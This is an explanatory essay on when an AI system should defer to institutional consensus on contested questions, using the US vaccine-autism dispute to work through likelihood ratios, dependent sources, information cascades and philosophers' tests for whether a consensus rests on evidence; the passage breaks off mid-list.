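# When an AI system should defer to institutional consensus on contested questions

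## What does it mean for an AI system to defer to a consensus?

An AI system defers to a consensus when it adopts a position because recognised bodies or most specialists hold it, rather than because it has weighed the evidence itself. This matters because people now ask chatbots many questions on which an official body has a settled position that a minority rejects. One in three adults seeks health advice from chatbots, for example, according to *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026).

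Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. The World Health Organization (WHO) says that vaccines do not cause autism. A minority, which now includes the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., disputes this. The chatbot can answer in four ways.

| Kind of answer | How it might read | What it commits the system to |
|---|---|---|
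| States the position as fact | The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. | The finding |
| Attributes the position to its holders | The WHO's vaccine safety committee has concluded that there is no causal link. | Only that the committee concluded this |
| Sets out both sides | The WHO committee finds no causal link; the US health secretary has long claimed that there is one. | That both camps exist and, by implication, that both deserve a hearing |
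| States a different view | The studies are too weak to settle the matter. | A judgement of its own against the committee's |

Real answers mix these. Ross's centre, a behavioural economics group at the University of Pennsylvania, tried about a dozen such questions on OpenAI's ChatGPT in October 2026. ChatGPT presented the autism finding as what the best available evidence shows, without naming an institution, but cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the advice to give two doses. When the testers asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks, it promised to separate real adverse effects from retracted findings but listed no papers. This informal test of one chatbot illustrates the kinds of answer but cannot show how common each one is.

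### Deference and the two kinds of evidence

Readers can't tell from an answer's wording whether the system deferred. A system could answer "no" by working through the studies or by copying the WHO committee, and these methods use different evidence. Direct evidence is data and arguments that bear on the question itself, such as the 2002 study that compared autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated Danish children. Evidence from agreement is the support a claim gets from the fact that certain people or bodies accept it. For anyone who has not read the studies, the committee's verdict is evidence from agreement, and its weight depends on how independently the people behind it reached their view.

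Relying on such evidence is often the only option. Miller's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* sets out the argument that some claims rest on more evidence than any one person can review. Different people check small parts of it, and only the group as a whole has the full justification.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses two views of how far people should rely on machines, and both apply equally well to a machine that defers to an institution. On the first, called preemptionism, the authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. The argument for it is that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own reasons will make you wrong more often. Critics reply that the authority may have missed a consideration that you hold, and that people inside a misguided community would never escape its errors by following this rule. Lange prefers a "total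 evidence" view, on which the authority's verdict is one reason to add to the others.

Only the first option is deference in the strict sense, though the difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. In Lange's own version, the user still defers by default unless one of four conditions holds: the question lies outside the authority's proven domain, the authority shows signs of systematic bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the authority plausibly did not consider. On a contested question, someone will always allege that at least one of these conditions holds, and most of the difficulty is in judging whether the allegation is true.

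### Three things that go by the name of consensus

An institutional consensus is the position that the recognised bodies, or the large majority of specialists in a field, publicly hold on a question. The term covers specialists' agreement on a finding, an official body's statement, and a policy recommendation. These usually match, but they diverged on childhood vaccines in the United States between November 2025 and August 2026.

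The WHO's Global Advisory Committee on Vaccine Safety reviewed the evidence on vaccines and autism several times between 2002 and 2012 and found each time that it did not support a causal relationship, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). The committee met again on 27 November 2025, examined 31 studies from 2010 to August 2025, and reached the same conclusion, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025).

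The CDC's statement, meanwhile, had reversed. Until that month, its web page had said that studies showed "no link" between vaccines and autism, as quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The new text, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, says that claim is not based on evidence because studies have not ruled out a link. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found that the page cited no new research, and quoted a former senior CDC official who had spoken with several of the agency's scientists, none of whom knew of the change. CDC officials said political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", remains above the new text under an agreement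 with the chair of a Senate committee, so a system that looks up the CDC's position can find both answers on one page.

The reversal is weak evidence about vaccines. The page relies on existing studies, including one that correlated aluminium adjuvants (ingredients that strengthen the immune response) with the rise in autism, though CDC acknowledges there that correlation does not prove causation. It also selects supplementary figures from a large Danish study that reported no increased risk. CDC does make one fair point. The US Institute of Medicine judged in 2012 that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccines, and a federal review in 2021 found no new studies on it. For MMR, CDC concedes that the same reviews report no association, with high strength of evidence. The sentence "vaccines do not cause autism" therefore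 combines claims that researchers have tested to very different degrees. But "not ruled out" is true of almost any exposure, so it gives no reason to suspect vaccines.

The recommendations changed separately. CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports that early in 2026 the CDC announced a schedule that would cut the number of recommended childhood immunizations from 17 to 11. In August a presidential order called for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. NPR's *5 questions parents may have after Trump's latest vaccine move* (2026) noted that no new research came with the order. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) reported that courts had already blocked similar changes and that states were increasingly setting policy without regard to federal advice. Even in calmer times, a recommendation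 depends on more than research findings. It also depends on how common a disease is, what a programme costs and what parents will accept, so two countries can agree on every finding about a vaccine and still put it on different schedules.

Of the three, specialists' agreement bears most directly on whether a claim is true, but it is also the hardest to observe. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* surveys proposals for deciding when a consensus exists. One philosopher requires complete agreement among the experts. Miller thinks this is too strict, because the field has a consensus that HIV causes AIDS even though a few scientists deny it. He holds that a consensus exists once a view is well institutionalised and its opponents are marginal. That test is workable, but it does not distinguish opponents who are marginal because they are wrong from those who are marginal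 because dissent ended their careers. Others count papers. The historian Naomi Oreskes sorted the abstracts of articles on global climate change and found none that were sceptical. But counting papers can miss disagreements, which expert groups sometimes hide to protect their reputation or the public's trust.

### Four ways in which a question can be contested

Specialists may disagree, leaving an AI system no consensus to defer to. Miller's book retells an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which four studies of whether dioxin causes cancer used the same rat liver slides but classified some of them differently and reached different results.

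Institutions can also disagree when specialists agree, as they have on the autism question since November 2025. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's own research effort had still produced no evidence of a link by August 2026. The question looks evenly split if an AI system counts the institutions on each side, but not if it examines what each one relied on.

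Before the CDC changed its page, the dispute was almost entirely among the public. In April 2025, KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 63% of US adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts that figure with decades of scientific consensus to the contrary. Public doubt of this sort reflects what people have heard, but it is poor evidence about vaccines. The CDC's revised page, which cited no new research, then made the dispute an institutional one almost overnight.

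Some disputes are over values. Whether a state should require vaccination for school entry depends partly on how much parental choice people would give up for fewer outbreaks, and people who accept the same numbers can still answer differently. Specialists have no special standing on that part of the question, so their agreement on it carries little weight. Values also affect findings. Douglas argues that the proper way to classify a borderline slide depends on whether a society fears cancer or over-regulation more.

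### How a language model comes by its positions

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. If thousands of passages in that collection confidently make a claim, the model will tend to make it too, whether those passages go back to a hundred studies or to one press release. The Star's *Don't believe everything chatbots tell you* (2026) reports that the data includes question-and-answer forums and social media, while the scientific part is typically limited to freely available articles, which make up only 30–50% of published studies. Official summaries are free and other sites copy them widely, so they probably often outweigh the studies behind them in the data.

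Developers then train the model further. Typically, people or other models rate its answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Some developers also publish rules on how their models should treat contested subjects. Anyone who rates answers about vaccines needs a standard to judge them by, and the consensus is the obvious one. Outside tests use the same standard. CIDRAP News' *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 test in which researchers asked several chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, then graded the responses by their agreement with scientific consensus. This is a sensible way to catch bad advice about cancer cures, but it cannot distinguish a model that weighed the evidence from one that repeats authorities, and it would mark correct answers as wrong wherever the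 consensus was mistaken.

Many chatbots also search for documents when they receive a question and write the answer from what they find. A designer can make such a chatbot defer by restricting the sources it uses. In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder notes in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. A system under that rule defers to official statements, which on autism no longer match what specialists agree on.

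Training text and ratings can make an AI system defer without anyone deciding that it should. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested widely used chatbots in 2026 against tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs. All of them nudged people away from the extremes and towards more moderate, expert-aligned positions, though xAI's Grok steered conversations to the centre-right on average. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the writer Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" for this reason. The pattern fits deference but does not prove it, because a model that weighed the evidence well would also side with the experts wherever they are right.

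### The two errors

An AI system that follows consensus too readily will repeat an institution's mistakes, and one that departs from it too readily will spread mistaken objections. Douglas describes the same two risks in science, where a researcher can accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. Miller explains that reducing one risk increases the other, and that how much evidence to demand depends on how bad each mistake would be.

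Scale makes both errors worse for AI. A doctor with a wrong idea misleads their own patients. *LLM Civic Discourse* estimates that language models probably reach billions of people through chatbots, search engines and other applications, and everyone who asks the same model a given question is likely to get much the same mistake.

There is recent evidence of the second error. *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) reports that the university's researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which private clinics promote stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading material from private providers. Chatbots did better on state propaganda. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test built on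 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

The first error is harder to catch in a test because the answer key is usually the consensus. The CDC's reversal shows how it could happen. A system with a fixed rule to follow the agency would have changed its answer on autism in November 2025 with no new research to justify the change. A rule to distrust every official statement would be no better, since it would leave users with the clinics' marketing. A system that treats every consensus alike can reduce one error only by making more of the other, but one that could tell when an agreement rests on evidence could make fewer of both.

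## Why is agreement evidence, and how much is lost when sources are not independent?

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. The strength of that evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the agreement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. You multiply your prior odds on the claim by this ratio to get your new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

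Consider an expert who answers yes-or-no questions in her field correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If she accepts a claim, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and someone who had thought the claim as likely true as false should now put it at 70%. Suppose that ten such experts all accept it. If they are independent, meaning that, given the truth, one expert's error does not make another's more likely, their ratios multiply:

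(0.7/0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800

Someone who had given the claim one chance in a hundred should now be about 98% sure of it.

The words "given the truth" matter because independent experts agree more often than people who guess by tossing a coin, since each expert is usually right. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* makes this point about any pair of reliable thinkers. Two of our experts, each right 70% of the time, will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) even if they work independently. Frequent agreement alone therefore doesn't show that experts copied each other, though frequently making the same mistakes would suggest it.

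The best-known result about independent opinions is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. Suppose a group has an odd number of members, each with the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If the members are our 70% experts, the majority has a 78% chance of being right in a group of three, 92% in a group of eleven and more than 99.99% in a group of 101.

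In the same calculation, each dissenter cancels one supporter. A six-to-four split among ten experts therefore has a ratio of (0.7/0.3)², about 5.4, and a 55-to-45 split among a hundred is as strong evidence as unanimous agreement among ten.

Miller notes that it is unclear when Condorcet's conditions hold in practice, or how anyone could tell. Independence is the harder condition for an institutional consensus to meet, because specialists in one field tend to read the same journals and learn the same methods, and they often work for the same few employers.

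### How many independent experts are ten dependent ones worth?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of sources. They focused mainly on numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), which keeps the mathematics manageable.

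Suppose that ten laboratories each measure the same quantity. Averaging their results reduces the errors that each laboratory makes separately, but it can't reduce an error that they all share, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument that all ten bought from the same supplier. If each estimate has error variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the average of k estimates has variance v[1 + (k − 1)r]/k. The average of n independent estimates would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

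n = k/[1 + (k − 1)r]

The ten laboratories count as ten when r = 0, about 1.8 when r = 0.5, and one when r = 1. At r = 0.5, adding another ninety laboratories would raise the effective number only to 1.98, because it can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler call the upper limits on precision "remarkably low".

This formula is only approximate for yes-or-no opinions. If we treat our ten experts as 1.8 independent ones, the ratio falls from 4,800 to about 4.7. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for a small yes-or-no case, in which three reports from one source agree and each report is right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, where the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, where it gives 1.36. The formula slightly overstates the number of independent reports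 in that case, but not by enough to matter much. Its error is far larger when the dependence comes from a rare event that affects every source.

### What a shared incentive does to the ratio

Suppose that, with probability q, an incentive such as the threat of losing a job makes all ten experts accept the claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise they judge independently, and each is right 70% of the time.

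If the claim is true, all ten can accept it either because the incentive was at work, which has probability q, or because it wasn't and all ten got the answer right, which has probability (1 − q)0.7¹⁰. If the claim is false, all ten can accept it because of the incentive, again with probability q, or because all ten happened to be wrong, with probability (1 − q)0.3¹⁰. The likelihood ratio is therefore

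[q + (1 − q)0.7¹⁰] / [q + (1 − q)0.3¹⁰]

If q is the chance of a distorting incentive, the likelihood ratio is about 4,800 when q is zero, 3.8 when q is 1%, and 1.25 when q is 10%. It falls so steeply because the probability that ten independent experts are all wrong is only about six in a million, so even a 1% chance of a distorting incentive is a far more likely explanation for unanimous error.

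The table gives the ratio for different numbers of experts who all agree.

| Experts who all agree | No incentive | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 69 | 49 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 29 | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 23 million | 1.8 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

At q = 1%, agreement among ten experts is weaker evidence than agreement between two. Ten experts who are each right only 70% of the time will rarely all agree, even on a true claim, so each further agreement makes it more likely that the incentive produced the result. For someone who began undecided about the claim, the probability that the incentive was at work rises from 1% to about 42% after ten agreements and 96% after twenty. By then, another agreement is almost no evidence about the claim.

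This depends on how hard the question is. Ten experts who are each right 99% of the time would usually be unanimous about a true claim anyway, and at q = 1% their agreement has a ratio of about 90. That all geographers think the earth is round is no reason to suspect them of corruption. But the ratio can't exceed 1/q, however many experts agree and however accurate they are, so a 10% chance of a distorting incentive limits it to 10.

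The formula for the effective number of sources greatly overstates the evidence in this case. At q = 1%, the correlation between two experts' errors on a false claim is about 0.02, so the formula would count the ten as about eight independent experts, with a ratio above 1,000. The true ratio is 3.8. The correlation is low because the experts are independent 99% of the time, but nearly all the cases in which they unanimously accept a false claim come from the remaining 1%. A profession's record of independent judgement on routine questions is therefore weak evidence that its members will judge independently on a question on which their careers depend.

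The exact numbers are not very reliable, because nobody can tell from general knowledge whether q is 0.1% or 10% for a given profession, and the ratio for ten experts falls from 29 to 1.25 between those values. The derivation is more useful for showing that, once a handful of experts have agreed, evidence about whether they were free to disagree is worth more than another expert's opinion.

### When perfect agreement is a warning

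*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same structure in other settings, including a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is right 70% of the time, but 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the result "British" 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five "British" results in a row. It then falls back towards 50%, because a long run makes the additive a more likely explanation.

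Gunn and colleagues' police line-up example draws on experiments in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and on an estimate that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is biased towards the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. They connect this to a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if all its judges had condemned him. They find that the rule had a sound statistical basis, but concede that the judges would have talked to each other and that the exact shape of their curves is unlikely to be right.

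The same effect means that a dissenter can strengthen a consensus. If nine of our ten experts accept the claim and one rejects it, the incentive can't have been present, because we assumed it would make all ten accept. The ratio is then (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880, compared with 3.8 for unanimity at q = 1%. That contrast is extreme because no real incentive works every time. If each expert under the incentive instead accepts with 95% probability, the ratio is about 37 for nine out of ten and 5.7 for all ten, so the dissenter still helps. This works only if the dissenter was under the same pressure as the others, because an objection from an outsider with nothing to lose is no evidence that insiders could have objected.

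The result is less bleak in two of the variations that Gunn and colleagues consider. If the distortion is more common when the claim is true, confidence levels off above 50% instead of falling back to 50%. If distorted answers are still slightly more accurate than chance, confidence first falls, then slowly climbs again as answers accumulate. An institution that defends its official position too fiercely, but usually picks a correct one, would resemble the first variation.

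### How people who judge sensibly can copy each other into error

Experts can also converge without any incentive to do so, because each sees what the others concluded. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this process, known as an information cascade, in 1992. Suppose our experts announce their verdicts one at a time. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

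1. The first expert has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Say that she accepts the claim.
2. The second expert can work out that her evidence favoured the claim. If his does too, he accepts it. If his evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume that he then follows his own. Say that he accepts as well.
3. The third expert now knows of two pieces of evidence for the claim. Even if her own piece points against it, the other two outweigh hers, so she accepts.
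4. The fourth expert realises that the third would have accepted whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He is in exactly the position that she was in, and he accepts too. So does everyone after him.

All ten experts agree, but only the first two verdicts contain any information, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.4 instead of the 4,800 that ten independent verdicts would give. In a long line of such experts, the cascade settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, no matter how many people join it. That is better than the 30% error rate of one expert working alone, but much worse than the near-zero error rate that a large group of independent experts would have under Condorcet's theorem.

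Each expert in the line makes the best available guess, but in doing so deprives later experts of evidence they could have used. If the third expert had published her evidence along with her verdict, the fourth could have weighed it himself. Cascades are therefore probably less dangerous among researchers who publish their data than among bodies that adopt one another's conclusions, such as a health ministry that copies a neighbouring country's guideline. They are also fragile, since one good public study can outweigh the two private pieces of evidence that started them.

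### Do followers add any weight?

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a general argument for when an extra supporter counts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The likelihood ratio for the guru and one follower together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by a second fraction:

P(follower agrees with the guru, if the claim is true) / P(follower agrees with the guru, if the claim is false)

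A blind follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. Goldman pointed out that this can also be true of a follower who doesn't always agree. If he agrees 80% of the time regardless of whether the guru is right, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. A guru who is right 70% of the time has a ratio of 2.3, and it stays at 2.3 however many such followers agree with him. A follower adds weight only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. This can happen if he reached his view separately or examined the guru's reasons closely enough to catch some mistakes.

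Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but gives the practice a qualified defence.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, went further in 2013. Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam in which a student called Chad copies an answer from Beth. If Chad double-checked the answer before copying it, his agreement makes it more credible. His agreement also helps if he only checked that Beth is good at logic, because it then amounts to a second opinion about her. Lackey accepts that Chad adds nothing if he simply parrots Beth, but she attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate her view of partial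 dependence with two experts who accept a claim after each reads the same new book. Each brings their own expertise to the book, so hearing from both is worth more than hearing from one.

Checking can make followers' agreement much stronger evidence. Suppose that each of the guru's nine followers has a 50% chance of noticing when he is wrong, and never rejects a correct answer. Each follower's agreement then doubles the ratio if their checks are independent, so the combined ratio for the guru and his followers is about 1,200. If each follower still checks independently but would notice only 10% of the guru's errors, the combined ratio is about 6. If all nine run the same check, and so catch the same half of his errors, their agreement doubles the ratio only once, to 4.7.

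Goldman's condition already allows for all of this, so I think the dispute is mostly about how often real followers check, and less about what their checking would imply.

A useful test, from Barnett's reply to Lackey, is whether someone who knew how two people form their answers could have been certain beforehand that they would agree. If Chad copies Beth's exam answer and always keeps it, however carefully he looks it over, his checking adds no evidence. If Chad vetted Beth and we already know that he approved of her, his approval is what should raise our confidence in her answer, and it would do so even if he were ill and missed the exam.

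The test also detects dependence between people who have never been in contact. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. Their unanimous verdict is worth exactly as much as one person's, since anyone could have predicted that they would all agree. A whole profession that relies on a single diagnostic test or statistical model is in a similar position. So when one institution endorses another's conclusion, it's worth asking how often the first has examined such conclusions and rejected them.

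### Why shared good evidence also makes experts dependent

Sources can be dependent without anything having gone wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) show in *Independent Opinions?* that two people's opinions will generally be correlated if anything influences both, even if the two never communicate. In one of their examples, sunny weather might make every juror at a trial more lenient. Shared evidence, such as fingerprints all the jurors have seen, also correlates their opinions, and if it is misleading, they are likely to go wrong together. Similarly, doctors who all rely on one pregnancy test will all be misled by a false negative.

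Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's theorem with one that allows for judgments that are not independent. They divide problems into easy ones, where the evidence and circumstances point to the right answer and each person is more likely right than wrong, and hard ones, where the evidence and circumstances are misleading and each person is more likely wrong than right. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy, rather than 100%.

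Suppose that 75% of problems are easy, and that our experts are right 90% of the time on those and 10% of the time on the rest. Each expert is right 70% of the time overall. But when all ten agree, the likelihood ratio is only about 3, compared with 2.3 for one expert alone. This happens even if nobody copies anyone and no incentives are involved. The other nine opinions mainly confirm that the first expert read the evidence correctly, and can't show whether that evidence was misleading.

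If the shared evidence misleads only 1% of the time, though, the same unanimity has a likelihood ratio of about 99. Good shared evidence leads experts to different answers depending on whether the claim is true, while an incentive of the kind described above leads them to the same answer either way. Counting the experts who agree doesn't show whether evidence or an incentive produced the agreement.

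New evidence therefore usually adds more than new readers of the old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that if a large group can approach certainty at all, it is probably when each member gathers independent evidence. In the vaccine case, the WHO committee's verdict is strong mainly because of the 31 studies it examined, and much less because of the number of people on the committee. If ten medical societies endorse the verdict after reading the committee's review, treating them as ten further confirmations would count the same studies again. One well-run study of children in a country nobody had yet examined would probably add more than all ten endorsements.

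## What shows that a consensus rests on evidence?

A consensus rests on evidence when its members agree because they, or people whose work they checked, found good reasons to believe the claim. The size of the majority can't show this, so philosophers and historians of science have looked for better signs in both the evidence behind a consensus and the people who hold it.

Public arguments tend to skip the step of showing that a consensus rests on evidence. In *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, Hawks discusses an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, who thinks people hear "scientific consensus" as something like the result of an opinion poll. Opponents can then discredit the consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree.

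### Ruling out the other explanations

The most detailed account dates from 2013. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, starts from the way people ordinarily explain things. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds the cheese chewed and sees a hole under the cupboard concludes that there is a mouse, because nothing else explains all three so well. We can ask in the same way what best explains why specialists agree. They may know the answer, but Miller lists three other possibilities:

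- **Luck.** The specialists are right but could easily have been wrong, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch.
- **Epistemic misfortune.** Something systematically misleads them, such as a prejudice they all share or evidence that points the wrong way, and they have little chance of noticing.
- **Motives unrelated to truth.** In 1956, leading geneticists drafted a US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements among them about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

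Miller then gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation. One is social calibration, which means the people who agree use their terms in the same way and share standards of evidence. Without it, they may agree only on wording. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, for example, countries endorsed a document whose key terms, such as "reproductive rights", each country could interpret in its own way. Calibration doesn't require agreement about everything. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same equations, so their consensus covers the equations and not any one interpretation.

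An outsider can look for a precise claim that all the specialists accept in the same sense. "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" is a better candidate than "vaccines do not cause autism", because researchers have tested some vaccines much more thoroughly than others.

Another condition is consilience, which means that different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. This makes it less likely that the specialists were lucky, or that one faulty method misled them all. A pattern that shows up under several types of microscope, for example, is unlikely to be a by-product of how one of them works. When a chemical is suspected of causing harm, toxicologists study animals and epidemiologists study people, and a flaw in the animal experiments is unlikely to recur in the human data.

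Miller asks only for apparent consilience, meaning that the available evidence seems to point one way and nobody has ignored or suppressed evidence against it. The standard is no stricter because scientists have no agreed way to combine evidence. Different methods of meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can lead to different conclusions from the same studies. An outsider can check whether the evidence seems to point one way by listing the methods behind a claim, but suppressed evidence is much harder to find.

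The remaining condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies find no link, chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air, and nobody can find a dubious assumption that the studies share. We then learn that tobacco companies supported every study. The evidence still appears to converge, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. To rule this out, we would want the same conclusion from publicly funded researchers, non-smokers and others with no stake in the industry.

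All three conditions come in degrees. A consensus that fails them may still be correct, and its members may still have good reasons, but their agreement adds nothing to those reasons.

### Does diversity matter if everyone uses the same data?

A varied group that reads one data set can catch mistakes in the reading, but it can't make the data more reliable. Suppose a data set points to the right answer 95% of the time, and specialists always read it correctly. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 19, no matter how many of them there are. A second, equally reliable data set with independent errors raises the ratio to 361, and a third raises it to about 6,900.

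If there is also a 1% chance that a sponsor arranged for every study to support the claim, whether or not it's true, the ratio becomes 16 with one data set, 72 with two and 85 with three. It can't exceed 100, however many data sets researchers collect. To get past that limit, we need evidence that the sponsor didn't control all the studies, which the same result from researchers with other funding would provide. The calculation supports Miller's view that convergence can't replace diversity.

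The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees. According to Miller, Stegenga thinks a sound consensus needs a process that includes all the evidence, judges it on several criteria and limits how freely people can interpret it. He accepts that diverse groups tend to do better on the first two, but thinks stricter methods can limit interpretation and that too much diversity makes this harder.

Four studies of dioxin classified the same rat liver slides differently, which makes the slides a good test of this dispute. A group of like-minded scientists might have read every borderline slide the same way and never noticed that another reading was possible. Stegenga could reply that they should set a rule for borderline slides before looking at any. That would make the readings consistent, but a group worried mainly about over-regulation might write a lenient rule. Diversity among scientists therefore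 still matters when data are ambiguous, even if everyone uses the same data.

Even results based on separate data may not be independent. The Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education organisation, describes how the physicist Robert Millikan made an honest mistake in measuring the charge of the electron. Later measurements each differed only slightly from the previous ones and took decades to settle at the value now accepted, probably because physicists looked harder for errors when a result surprised them than when it matched their expectations. An outsider could look for this bias by checking whether results drift slowly in one direction instead of scattering around a fixed value.

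Miller also wants diversity to protect against influences nobody has thought of, and compares this to how a clinical trial controls for unknown differences between patients. The comparison is limited because trials do this by assigning patients at random, and nobody assigns scientists to a field at random. The members of a community drawn from forty countries may still have learned the same methods from the same textbooks.

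Some critics object that science produced good theories for centuries while it excluded most people. Miller replies that those communities still had some diversity, and that having less of it made them miss things. He gives the example of biologists, who long overlooked the egg's active role in fertilisation because they pictured it as a passive Sleeping Beauty. This shows that diversity helps, but not how much of it a community needs before outsiders should trust its agreement.

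### Agreement among people who have nothing else in common

Aviezer Tucker's 2003 account, as Miller describes it, sets three conditions, all concerning the people who agree. They must not have been coerced, as Soviet biologists were when they risked being sent to the Gulag for rejecting Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation. They must have no interest, ideology, bias or power relationship in common that would explain why they agree. And the group must be large, because a few very different people might agree by chance. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If patients differ in everything except the drug they took, the drug explains why they recovered.

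An outsider applying Tucker's test would look for something the members share other than the evidence. This is easier than judging their research, but the philosopher Miriam Solomon objects that it isn't enough, because members can have different biases that happen to favour the same conclusion. Miller agrees, and argues that such biases helped sustain the mistaken belief that excess acid causes stomach ulcers.

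Tucker replies that such coincidences are improbable. Suppose that a field has five camps, each with its own bias, and each bias is as likely to favour a claim as to oppose it. If bias alone decided, all five would accept a given false claim about 3% of the time. If the specialists reach agreement on half of all true claims, their agreement is about 16 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. So Tucker is right that such agreement is good evidence on any one question. But in a field with 300 such questions, all five biases would favour the same claim about nine times, so Solomon should find examples easily.

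The reply also depends on how complete the agreement is. Miller imagines 100 people who are each 95% likely to believe something. All 100 will believe it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will believe it 99% of the time. Tucker avoids this problem by requiring complete agreement, which Miller rejects as too strict.

Deciding what counts as having something in common is also difficult. Miller gives the example of leaders of the world's orthodox religions, who disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality. He thinks they agree by accident. Tucker could answer that they all defer to old traditions, so they are not varied in the relevant way. This defends his condition but makes it harder to use, because an outsider has to think of the right trait to check.

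Tucker's test also applies to dissenters. According to Vridar's *How to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025), he allows outsiders to discount dissenters who are similar enough for a shared bias to explain their dissent. This helps with manufactured dissent, in which an interested party tries to make a settled question look open. Miller cites research by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who traced sceptical claims about climate change to politically motivated people outside the field. But anyone can find some trait that dissenters share, so an outsider should examine the majority just as closely.

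### Has anyone tried to prove it wrong?

The philosopher Helen Longino looks at how a community handles criticism. In Miller's summary, she counts an agreement as knowledge if the community follows four norms:

- Its members can criticise one another in public, for example in journals.
- They take up criticism instead of merely tolerating it.
- They judge theories by publicly recognised standards.
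- Only intellectual ability and relevant expertise decide who may take part.

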